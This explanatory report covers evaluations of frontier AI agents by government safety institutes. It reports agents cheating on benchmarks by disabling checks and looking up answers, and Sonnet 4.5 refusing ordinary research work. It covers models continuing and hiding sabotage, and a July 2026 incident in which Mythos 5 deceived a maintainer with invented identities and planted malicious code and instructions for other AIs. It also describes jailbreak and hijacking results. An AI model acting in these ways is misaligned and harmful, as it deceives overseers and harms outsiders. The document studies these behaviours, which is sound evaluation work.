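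CAISI searched its old transcripts, the full records of what each agent wrote and did. On Cybench, the set of 40 competition tasks, it found that GPT-5 had solved three tasks and o3 had solved one by finding flags or walkthroughs online. These cases made up only 0.3% of the Cybench transcripts, but the transcripts covered 11 models, and the other nine had no such cases. If GPT-5 made one attempt per task, losing those three solutions would cut its score by 7.5 percentage points. The effect would be smaller if it made several attempts, and CAISI's number of attempts varied by model.

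On SWE-Bench Verified, o3 solved two tasks by looking up newer versions of the code, in which someone had already fixed the bug. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, passed five tasks by tricks such as disabling the check that was failing. With one attempt at each of 498 tasks, removing these solutions would lower o3's score by 0.4 percentage points and o4-mini's by one percentage point.

Cheating was most common on CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, where it produced 4.8% of results. In these tasks the agent has to exploit a particular known flaw, but the scoring software checks only for the effect, such as a server that stops responding. GPT-4o passed one task by sending random data to the server until the server stopped working. Several models used the same loopholes, so the tasks were as much at fault as any one model.

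UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, reported unprompted cheating behaviour in all its cyber capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from the institute's chart. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. GPT-5.4's rate comes from 67 of 475 runs, so its 95% Wilson interval is about 11% to 17.5%, which is too wide to rank the three OpenAI models. UK AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat.

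Some models searched for solutions online, and others attacked machines that were not targets, including the one they were running on. When UK AISI accidentally made one task impossible, the model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into UK AISI's own test systems. The attempt triggered a security alert but did no damage.

### Finding it and removing it

Agents produce far more text than people can read, so both institutes use language models to help search the transcripts. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a tool built on Inspect. Three reviewer models each receive the transcript, the task's intended solution and a list of known tricks, with examples. Each model flags suspected cheating and rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports cases with an average rating of at least 5. Staff then checked every case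 of successful cheating by hand.

The threshold reduces false alarms, but it can exclude real cases. If one reviewer gave a confidence of 9 and the other two each gave 2, the average would be 4.3 and the case would not be counted. CAISI therefore treats its percentages as lower bounds. UK AISI does the same with the results of its own monitor, which it tested on examples of cheating that staff had found by hand.

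Asking the model whether it cheated is much less reliable. In UK AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. In some transcripts, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

Once evaluators have found cheating, they must decide how to score it. The clearest example comes from METR, which tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct agent. METR (2026) calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

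| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | — |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts avoids assuming that the model would have failed, but here it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

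UK AISI says its staff manually review transcripts for all its published capability evaluations and that, to the best of their knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated the results. It does not give scores before and after removing cheating, so readers cannot tell how much the review changed them. The assurance also depends on how much of each transcript the staff read. Their review was already incomplete for Sonnet in 2024, and runs have since become much longer.

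Transcript review can also miss cases where a model learned a task's solution during training. The model may produce the right steps, and the transcript will look like an honest success. Private tasks reduce this risk, but blocking the internet during the test does not.

Both institutes have tried to make cheating harder. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the centre decided to run coding tests offline and to limit internet access in cyber tests to software installation and a list of approved sites. It also rewrote its rules, which had gaps and were sometimes too broad. For example, its old CVE-Bench prompt could be read as forbidding agents to download the target's source code, which human researchers often do.

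Restricting internet access makes an evaluation less realistic, since real attackers can use the internet. UK AISI left access on for this reason in one evaluation in July 2026, and the AI agents took action against real people and organisations.

### Checking a published score

Readers need to know the limits of a test to judge a failure. The Kimi K3 assessment reports that the model finished "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts within 100 million tokens. A curve of success against token budget is more informative, because it shows whether the model was still improving when the test stopped. A METR note from July 2026 argues that the raw score is enough if the curve is flat. UK AISI says it now tests frontier models at several budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for each test.

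Evaluators can also publish transcripts, or at least explain how they reviewed them. For example, when users discovered that agents on SWE-Bench could find future fixes in the history of the code they were repairing, the benchmark's public archive of transcripts let them check how much this had affected the leaderboard. Where the tasks must stay private, CAISI recommends sharing a representative sample.

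Reviewing transcripts can also reveal errors that lower scores. UK AISI staff examined 6,390 transcripts for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* and found refusals and faulty tools as well as genuine failures.

Finally, an evaluator can reproduce one of the developer's own results before running new tests. CAISI did this for GLM-5.2 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition. It ran a compressed version of the model on its own servers, so a score much lower than the developer's would have suggested a faulty installation or damage from the compression. CAISI also reproduced the developer's GPQA-Diamond result for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

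This is a good check that the model itself works, but neither test requires an agent to use tools over hundreds of steps. A model could match the developer's score on science questions and still do badly on a cyber task because of a faulty tool or an unsuitable prompt. To rule that out, CAISI would also have to reproduce a result from one of the developer's agent tests.

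## Tests of safeguards and of unsanctioned behaviour

The July 2026 evaluation in which agents acted against real people was a capability test, meant to measure whether the models could solve a cyber range. UK AISI learned by accident how some of them behave when the task is hard and nobody is watching closely. The institute also runs tests designed to study behaviour. Its safeguard tests measure whether a user can get harmful help from a system, and its alignment tests measure whether a model works against its developers or users when it has the chance.

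Behaviour is harder to establish than ability. One working exploit is enough to show that a model can write exploits. But a safeguard test applies to a whole product, including filters that the developer can change overnight without changing the model, so the result may be out of date by release. The result of an alignment test depends on the scenario, because a model that behaves well as a research assistant might behave badly when given an impossible task. Finding no failures is weak evidence in both cases, since the testers may have missed the jailbreak or situation that would have caused one. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, a post from November 2025, calls finding out whether models will misbehave "a significantly harder scientific problem" than finding out what they can do.

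### Safeguards on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

For the launch of GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, OpenAI gave UK AISI access to the model and a set of malicious cyber requests that the safeguards should have blocked. The institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. According to OpenAI's system card, the jailbreak worked on every request in the set, including in long exchanges where GPT-5.5 acted as an agent.

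OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, so the six-hour result applies to an earlier version. UK AISI could not verify the final configuration because the version OpenAI provided was misconfigured. Other outside testers also attacked the system, and OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. That result covers only known jailbreaks, so it does not show how long a new team would need to find another.

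If experts can defeat a public model's safeguards in six hours, that is a reason to restrict access to such models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* instead takes the result to suggest that Anthropic may have been too cautious in limiting Mythos Preview to a small group, since OpenAI had released a similarly capable model to everyone.

Tests of the next release, GPT-5.6, suggest that the updates had not solved the problem. UK AISI tested the system in rounds and reported jailbreaks to OpenAI, which changed the system in response. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round, often within hours. Some let the model work through long tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, apparently without making it less capable. OpenAI tried to fix these jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find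 similar ones.

Unlike criminals, the testers could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the reasoning of the model that checks for harmful content, and they could see immediately how the filters had labelled each attempt. An outsider of equal skill would probably need longer. But an outsider has no deadline, and in February 2026 UK AISI had already announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The number of expert hours is useful for comparing two versions of a system under the same test conditions, but it is a poor estimate of how long the safeguards will hold in public use.

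OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks because a serious cyberattack takes an agent dozens or hundreds of exchanges. Its monitoring system caught 80.6% of the high-risk cases in a deliberately difficult cyber test set. If an attacker had to get five harmful requests past the system, and each had an independent 19.4% chance of getting through, all five would succeed only about 0.03% of the time. With a universal jailbreak, the chances are far from independent, because whatever gets the first request through will probably work for the others too.

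OpenAI tested its safeguards against the strongest universal jailbreak that its own automated search had found. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks in a public cyber benchmark, almost the same as its normal 83.6%. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded 10% of the time at first and never after further changes. This shows how much safeguards can reduce the danger from one known jailbreak. It doesn't rule out others, and UK AISI found new ones in every round.

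Users of open-weight biological models can get around external filters, so UK AISI studied a different safeguard for these models, leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 the institute reported that this was effective and did little damage to useful abilities, but that further training by someone who wanted to restore the dangerous abilities might undo it.

### Would a model sabotage safety research?

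AI companies increasingly use their own models to help with safety research. A model that objected to the purpose of that research could secretly sabotage it, for example by weakening a monitor or spoiling the data meant to train its successor. UK AISI published tests for such sabotage in November 2025 and April 2026.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, describe the first round in full. The November post covered Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and the full account adds OpenAI's GPT-5. Each scenario placed the model inside an AI company as a research assistant with coding tools. The researchers varied four things:

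- the purpose of the research, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself, or just better at mathematics;
- the work involved, such as writing training data or choosing a monitor;
- whether the research would change the tested model itself or a different one;
- whether the model worked alone or with a user.

A second model, Sonnet 4.5, played the user and made up the output of every command that the tested model ran, so no real company or user took part. It could also rewind the conversation and try another approach if the tested model refused or remarked that the situation looked like a test. Because a single run could branch into several conversations, the researchers counted results in the last branch only, in any branch, and as an average over all branches.

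They found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but staff read a sample of these and judged each one they read to be a false alarm, in which the model had made a reasonable choice but not the best one.

More strikingly, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often openly refused to help. For example, they objected to research that would reduce models' autonomy, or said that an AI system should not take part in its own training without proper human approval. Open refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage, since the researchers know the work has not been done. It is still a nuisance, and it also happened outside the tests, when Sonnet 4.5 once declined to help UK AISI's staff format the descriptions of these scenarios.

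In the second round, the refusals almost disappeared in the newest models. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* covers pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, along with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The suite grew to 297 scenarios, and the models now always worked alone. Again, no model began to sabotage the research on its own initiative.

Zero is reassuring, but it leaves room for a low rate. If a model sabotages a fraction $p$ of such tasks, and the institute ran each scenario once, the largest $p$ that would still produce no sabotage at least 5% of the time satisfies

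$$(1-p)^{297} = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx 1\%.$$

A company that gave the model 10,000 similar tasks could then see about 100 cases of sabotage. Repeated runs would lower the limit somewhat. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which is the main thing in doubt.

The second round added a *continuation test*. UK AISI used a separate model to write the beginning of a sabotage attempt, including the reasoning behind it, and presented this to the tested model as its own earlier work. A well-behaved model should notice the problem and report or correct it. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7.

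Mythos Preview was also much more likely to hide its sabotage. In cases where the earlier work included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage, Mythos Preview's private reasoning conflicted with what it told the user 65% of the time, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. If those rates held for all cases of continued sabotage, Mythos Preview would have continued and disguised the sabotage in about 4.6% of continuation tests, and the other two models in at most about 0.3%. UK AISI doesn't know why the models differ.

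The continuation results are harder to apply to real use than the unprompted ones. In real use, a model rarely finds that it has apparently already started a sabotage attempt, although it might take over a task from another model that had gone wrong. The 7% is therefore evidence that Mythos Preview sometimes fails to act as a check on bad work it inherits, not an estimate of how often it would sabotage anything. That failure matters to a company that hopes to have its models supervise each other.

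Anthropic was closely involved in both rounds. It supplied the unreleased models and, in the first round, access to its models' full reasoning. The test software extends Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic had released, and the simulated workplace copies Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. UK AISI wrote the scenarios and checked the results, so Anthropic's involvement probably did little to bias the counts, but it does limit what they cover. Every model in the second round was a Claude model, and in the first round the researchers couldn't read GPT-5's reasoning, so they were less likely to detect any planning by that model.

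### How often the models suspected a test

A model that recognises a test might behave better than it otherwise would. In the first round, Souly and colleagues counted how often the models raised the possibility of a test without being asked. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it. The corresponding figures for Opus 4.5 were 12.7% and 17.1%. GPT-5 never did so, but its reasoning was hidden, so this is weak evidence that it didn't recognise the tests.

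Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test less often than Sonnet 4.5, but was apparently at least as able to recognise one. When the researchers showed the models pairs of transcripts and asked which one came from a test, Opus 4.5 did slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 in some comparisons.

The researchers also tried to find out what made the tests recognisable. They ran real coding tasks from UK AISI's own use of Claude Code through the simulator. The models could hardly tell the simulated versions from the originals. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were much easier to identify as tests. The simulated workplace was therefore fairly convincing, and it was the assignment that made models suspicious, since few real users ask a coding assistant to change a future model's values.

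Souly and colleagues point out that suspicion of this kind may do limited harm to the test. If a real request to retrain a model looks as suspicious as the simulated one, the model will treat it as a possible test too, and may behave as it did in the simulation. This argument is good as long as real requests look as artificial as the scenario, but it weakens as companies make them routine, because a model that sees such requests every day has less reason to treat any one of them as a test.

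In the second round, all four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that test results alone are a weaker basis for policy than many current frameworks assume.

### The incident of July 2026

Three months after the second round, UK AISI observed serious misbehaviour outside any simulation. It was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. It had asked the models to attack only the simulated networks. It had also turned off the filters against cyber misuse, and had left the agents connected to the internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.

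UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, identifies 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. The table shows how they were distributed. The figures for the other five models were calculated by subtraction.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
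| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by Mythos 5 to get malicious code into a public open-source project, apparently as a way of solving the exercise. The agent invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent harmful files and messages to real people and tried to plant instructions for other AI systems to follow.

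The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who received suspicious code opened it only in an isolated environment. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being alert.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. The runs were not independent, so the usual statistical tests, which would show a real difference between the models, are unreliable here. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same exercise, along with instructions for using accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. Some of the nine Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned action may therefore have resulted from an earlier one.

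On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers from a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code proposal. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. They then searched all 122 runs with automated tools and by hand. They also worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left behind.

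The response was fast, but the actions had started three days earlier. UK AISI had general monitoring of its network but nothing designed to watch what agents did during a test. It had some warning of the risk, because the findings on cheating it published on 21 July included agents attacking machines outside their task. It accepts that it had judged the risk of open internet access for earlier, weaker models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

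Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing organisation disclosed similar cases on the same day. Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude reached real systems during cybersecurity evaluations by another partner. The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. UK AISI's agents had internet access by design, so they had less reason to assume that everything they reached was part of the exercise.

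### Causes and changes

UK AISI's first explanation was that the agents were trying to finish the task. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, which may have pushed it toward breaking them. But that mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the range properly.

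According to OpenAI, the prompt also did not explain how the agents could and could not use the internet, although it identified the networks they could attack and listed several systems that were off limits. This omission could excuse an agent for looking up a hint online, but it is a much weaker excuse for deceiving a stranger. A human security tester with the same instructions would know that permission to attack one network does not extend to people outside it. The institute says it was previously unclear whether models with alignment training needed such instructions.

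It is also uncertain whether Mythos 5 understood that its targets were real. The technical report, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, describes them as "what were, in practice, real people and organisations". The agent's attempt to hide what it had done shows that it was taking other people's reactions into account, but a model that thought it was in an exercise might do the same. It is debatable whether such a mistake would make the behaviour less worrying. If a model can't tell a real maintainer from a simulated one, its restraint toward real people is unreliable even if it would never knowingly harm them.

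On 23 October, UK AISI published a separate analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack and draws lessons for the behaviour and oversight of models. The title implies that the model failed as well as the test. In its August report, the institute had already accepted that its own design choices enabled the behaviour to some degree. Both can be true, since a better-aligned model would not have attempted the actions and better network controls would have stopped them.

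The changes that the institute announced in August mainly concern the test environment:

- Staff must justify internet access for each evaluation, and the cyber ranges will get detailed controls on what agents can reach.
- New monitoring will watch evaluations as they run and be able to block actions outside the task.
- Extra checks will confirm that a task has a solution by the intended route.

The institute also began to audit its past evaluations for similar behaviour and said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review. On 1 October it reported on the security changes made so far and the work that remained. When it tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy in November, the model had no internet access.

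### GPT-6 Astra in simulations

The incident also led UK AISI to start testing whether agents carry out unauthorised *supply-chain attacks*, which reach a target by tampering with software the target relies on. In a simulated evaluation published on 28 September, GPT-6 Astra carried out these attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

OpenAI had reached a more favourable conclusion when it released the model. Its safety overview summarises alignment tests in which Astra generally broke security and safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* contrasts the company's account of a better-aligned model with outside evaluators' findings that Astra went beyond the scope of its tasks.

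Both results could be right, because a new model can break rules less often overall than its predecessor while breaking one kind of rule more often. A supply-chain attack also takes skill, so a more capable model may attempt one where a weaker model would have given up, even if both are equally willing to break rules. If skill explains the finding, it is weaker evidence about Astra's alignment, but the attacks are still as serious for the owners of the software.

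OpenAI added a caveat to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 9 September, six days after publication, according to the card's change log. The caveat states that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", which applies equally to UK AISI's sabotage tests. Astra's simulated attacks are stronger evidence in one respect, because a failure shows that the model will behave this way under at least some conditions.

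### Whether simulations predict behaviour in use

The sabotage tests did not predict the July incident and were not designed to. They checked whether a model would secretly work against its assignment, whereas Mythos 5 pursued its assignment too hard and harmed outsiders in doing so. It was also newer than any model in the published tests. The incident therefore doesn't refute the earlier result, but it shows that good results on tests for one kind of misbehaviour are weak evidence about other kinds.

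Some evidence suggests that behaviour in simulations carries over to real work. Sonnet 4.5 refused real requests from UK AISI's researchers for reasons much like those it gave in the simulations, and Opus 4.5 also refused one of these requests when staff tried it. These are only two anecdotes, and both involve refusals, which models make openly. A model that misbehaved only when it was confident of escaping notice would be far harder to catch in a simulation.

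A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also distort results in either direction. In a sabotage scenario, the model might behave better because it expects someone to check its work. In a cyber exercise, it might behave worse because it thinks the target isn't real and nobody will be hurt. Even an evaluator who knows that a model suspected a test can't tell whether to adjust the measured rate of misbehaviour up or down.

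It is also hard to remove every clue about where a model is running. In April 2026, UK AISI placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated part of its research platform and tried to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still worked out the institute's name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model in an evaluation might use such clues without mentioning them.

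Simulations are most useful for finding kinds of failure and for comparing models on the same scenarios, as with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 on the continuation test. They are much less useful for estimating how often a failure will happen in use, because nobody knows how often real work resembles the scenarios. One alternative is an OpenAI method in which a new model redoes parts of real coding sessions by the company's staff. By this measure, GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than its predecessor in most categories, but OpenAI found no severe cases. Records of real sessions are realistic but contain few of the rare, high-stakes situations that UK AISI writes scenarios about. They also belong to the developers, and in its first round of sabotage tests the institute had only its own staff's real sessions for comparison.

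## Security, cost and political content in the US reports on Chinese models

CAISI published its first report on Chinese models on 30 September 2025. NIST lists 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI built privately with universities and other federal agencies. CAISI ran them on three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Apart from the capability scores, these were the main findings:

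| Subject | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hijacking | R1-0528 against American frontier models | 12 times as likely to obey planted instructions |
| Jailbreaking | R1-0528 against American models, using a common jailbreak | Answered 94% of malicious requests, against 8% |
| Political content | DeepSeek models against American models | Repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives |
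| Cost | GPT-5-mini against V3.1 | GPT-5-mini cost 35% less for similar performance |
| Adoption | Downloads of DeepSeek models since January 2025 | Up nearly 1,000% |

CAISI has since repeated several of these comparisons with newer Chinese models, and some of them came out quite differently.

### Agent hijacking

In CAISI's tests, hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details, all in a simulated environment. The 12-times figure is for R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so it is the most favourable figure for DeepSeek.

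*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models, or about nine times as often. Ratios like this depend heavily on the smaller number. If the American rate had been 3%, the ratio would have been about 12, and at 5%, about seven. The gap in percentage points would hardly have changed, and it is large enough to matter to any company whose agents read email from strangers.

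The July 2026 report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 explains how CAISI now runs these tests. CAISI's private benchmark, HijackEval, places the agent in a simulated workspace with emails, calendar events and documents. The attacker's instructions can appear in any of these three and call for one of four malicious tasks, which makes 12 combinations. To imitate an attacker who practises before the real attempt, CAISI tries 31 publicly available attacks on a development set for each model and combination, then runs the most effective one on separate test cases.

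None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, but a developer can train a model to resist attacks that are already public. NIST has stressed that security tests must keep adapting. HijackEval therefore also uses an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds of this search than the other open-weight models, though fewer than the closed American ones. CAISI ran the search five times, but only on one of the 12 combinations, so it was right to say only that GLM-5.2 "appears potentially more robust" than other Chinese open-weight models. Even so, the figure of 12 times is no longer a safe description of Chinese models in general.

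### Jailbreaks and safeguards

The jailbreaking result of 94% against 8% applies only to the model versions tested. Tom's Hardware points out that DeepSeek released V3.2 in the same week as the report, too late for CAISI to include it. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), an outside benchmark, later found that jailbreaks succeeded in 9.6% of attempts against V3.2 and 45.3% against a variant called V3.2-Speciale, an almost fivefold difference between two models from the same developer with nearly the same name. These rates cannot be compared directly with CAISI's 94% for R1-0528, because the two evaluations used different requests and attacks.

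CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards in three ways. The first used 30 openly malicious cyber requests, such as building an attack tool or evading a company's defences. CAISI made each request plainly, then again with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on GLM-5.2. The model refused most requests both times. The jailbreak also tended to make its answers less detailed, so an attacker who got past the refusal often gained little.

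In the second test, CAISI gave the model ten tasks from ExploitBench, in which an agent must turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a working attack. CAISI counted how many messages each model completed before its safeguards stopped it, up to 300. GLM-5.2 never refused. Its safeguards seem to react more to how a person describes a task than to what the task involves, and an attacker can easily leave out the malicious purpose. However, security researchers also write exploits for legitimate reasons, so a model that refused all such work would be less useful to defenders.

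The third test covered sensitive questions in biology. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models, but many more than the American models, and in more detail. CAISI measured compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a fluent wrong answer would count against a model as much as a correct one. The test therefore doesn't show how much GLM-5.2's answers would help someone make a weapon.

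Its successor, GLM-5.3, seems to be no better protected. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques did not work on Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and check the result for that model.

Resistance to jailbreaks offers little protection against people who run an open-weight model themselves, since they can edit the weights to remove its refusals (*abliteration*). It matters more when a company builds a public chatbot on the model, because the chatbot's users control only their prompts. Resistance to hijacking helps even people who run the model themselves, because the attacker is an outsider who cannot edit the weights. The hijacking results are therefore more relevant than the 94% jailbreaking figure to a business deciding whether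 to use a Chinese model as an agent.

### Tests on CAISI's own servers

CAISI downloaded the weights of the DeepSeek and Z.ai models and ran them on its own cloud servers. It did not test either company's online service or other companies' hosted versions of the models. It tested the American models through their developers' services, and in the security and safeguard tests it used the same filters that ordinary customers get.

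The safeguard tests compare American products, including their outer filters, with Chinese models that have no outer filters. CAISI defends this by saying, correctly, that a person running GLM-5.2 at home would have the same configuration. But the results are weak evidence about Z.ai's own service, where the company may have added filters. CAISI acknowledges that tests of the hosted services might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

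There is some evidence that hosting also changes political answers. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared R1 with a group of mostly Western models on 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China. R1's answers differed consistently from the group's, but those of the version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. Ticong concludes from CAISI's use of local weights that the censorship is part of the model. That is probably true of the censorship CAISI observed, since there was no outside service to add it, but a company that hosts the model can evidently change how much of it reaches users.

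### Political content

For the DeepSeek report, CAISI asked 190 questions about Chinese history and politics in English and Chinese, according to iHLS, a technology news site. It then counted how often the answers repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. According to Ticong, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated them in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for the American models.

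CAISI extended the test in December 2025, in a short evaluation of Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking. It gave the model a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of each question's party talking points that the model's answer endorses. An answer that endorses one of five talking points scores 20%.

Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and lower still in Spanish and Arabic. R1-0528, which CAISI called the most censored Chinese model it had tested, scored about the same in Chinese. CAISI had added questions and talking points since September, so these scores are not comparable with those in the DeepSeek report, such as the 12% for V3.1.

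CAISI describes the results as censorship, but the score measures agreement with official talking points. A model that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings endorses no talking points, so the score could miss the most obvious form of censorship. Tests by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, suggest that this problem is limited. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) found that DeepSeek's latest model often refuses political questions, but other recent Chinese models rarely do and often endorse official positions instead.

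Part of the difference between languages may come from training data. Osmonbekov (2026) reports on a study in *Nature* that found Chinese state media in the data used to train AI models. The American models GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. But training data is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Ozerov found much larger differences between languages in Chinese models than in American ones. CAISI therefore needed American models as a control to show how much of V3.1's 12% was peculiar to DeepSeek.

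Ozerov also found that a model's political lean depends on how people use it. Models generally gave answers less favourable to China when they were told they were working for a US company or were run inside software for coding agents. Forcing the models to answer yes or no sometimes changed the results substantially, and made them more likely to reason about what answer the tester expected. A single alignment score fairly summarises how a model answers one set of questions in one format, but an American company that uses the model to write code may rarely see that behaviour.

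CAISI's 2026 evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 contain no results on political content. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to complain that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing such results and to ask whether it would test future models for propaganda. Under the AI Action Plan, CAISI is to publish these evaluations only "as appropriate", so the omission does not clearly breach its instructions.

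### Cost

CAISI compares the whole cost of completing a task, because a model with low prices can still be expensive to use if it writes much more than other models to reach the same answer. It first chooses an American *reference model* of similar ability, then compares the cost of using each model on the tasks that both solve.

The cost comparison depends largely on which US model is used as the reference. In 2025 it was GPT-5-mini, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*. GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 across 13 performance benchmarks, so V3.1 cost about 54% more ($1 / 0.65 \approx 1.54$). MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, wrongly reported it as 35% more. NIST's heading for this finding describes DeepSeek models as costing more than "comparable U.S. models", although the figure comes from a single American model.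 A comparison with GPT-5, the larger and more expensive model in the same family, would probably have favoured DeepSeek.

NIST describes in more detail how CAISI chose an American model to compare with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it evaluated in April 2026. CAISI ruled out models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. On CAISI's combined scale of ability, GPT-5.4 mini scored 749 and V4 Pro scored 800, which means V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task are about 1.3 times those of GPT-5.4 mini.

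This rule disadvantages the Chinese model because it excludes the expensive American models from the comparison. It makes sense for a buyer who wants to know whether any American model offers the same quality for less, but it can't show whether American models are cheaper in general. V4 Pro still cost less on five of the seven benchmarks CAISI compared, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. NIST gives no overall average, so a typical user's savings are unknown.

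CAISI used the developers' own list prices. If a model reads $U$ tokens of new input and $R$ tokens of stored input, and writes $O$ tokens of output, the cost of a task is

$$C = p_U U + p_R R + p_O O,$$

where each $p$ is the price of one token of that kind. The 50-step agent used earlier to explain weighted tokens reads 50,000 new tokens, rereads 2.4 million and writes 50,000. At the prices NIST lists, the same run would cost:

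| Type of token | Number | V4 Pro, per million | V4 Pro, cost | GPT-5.4 mini, per million | GPT-5.4 mini, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 50,000 | $1.74 | $0.087 | $0.75 | $0.038 |
| Stored input | 2.4 million | $0.0145 | $0.035 | $0.075 | $0.180 |
| Output | 50,000 | $3.48 | $0.174 | $4.50 | $0.225 |
| Total | 2.5 million | | $0.296 | | $0.443 |

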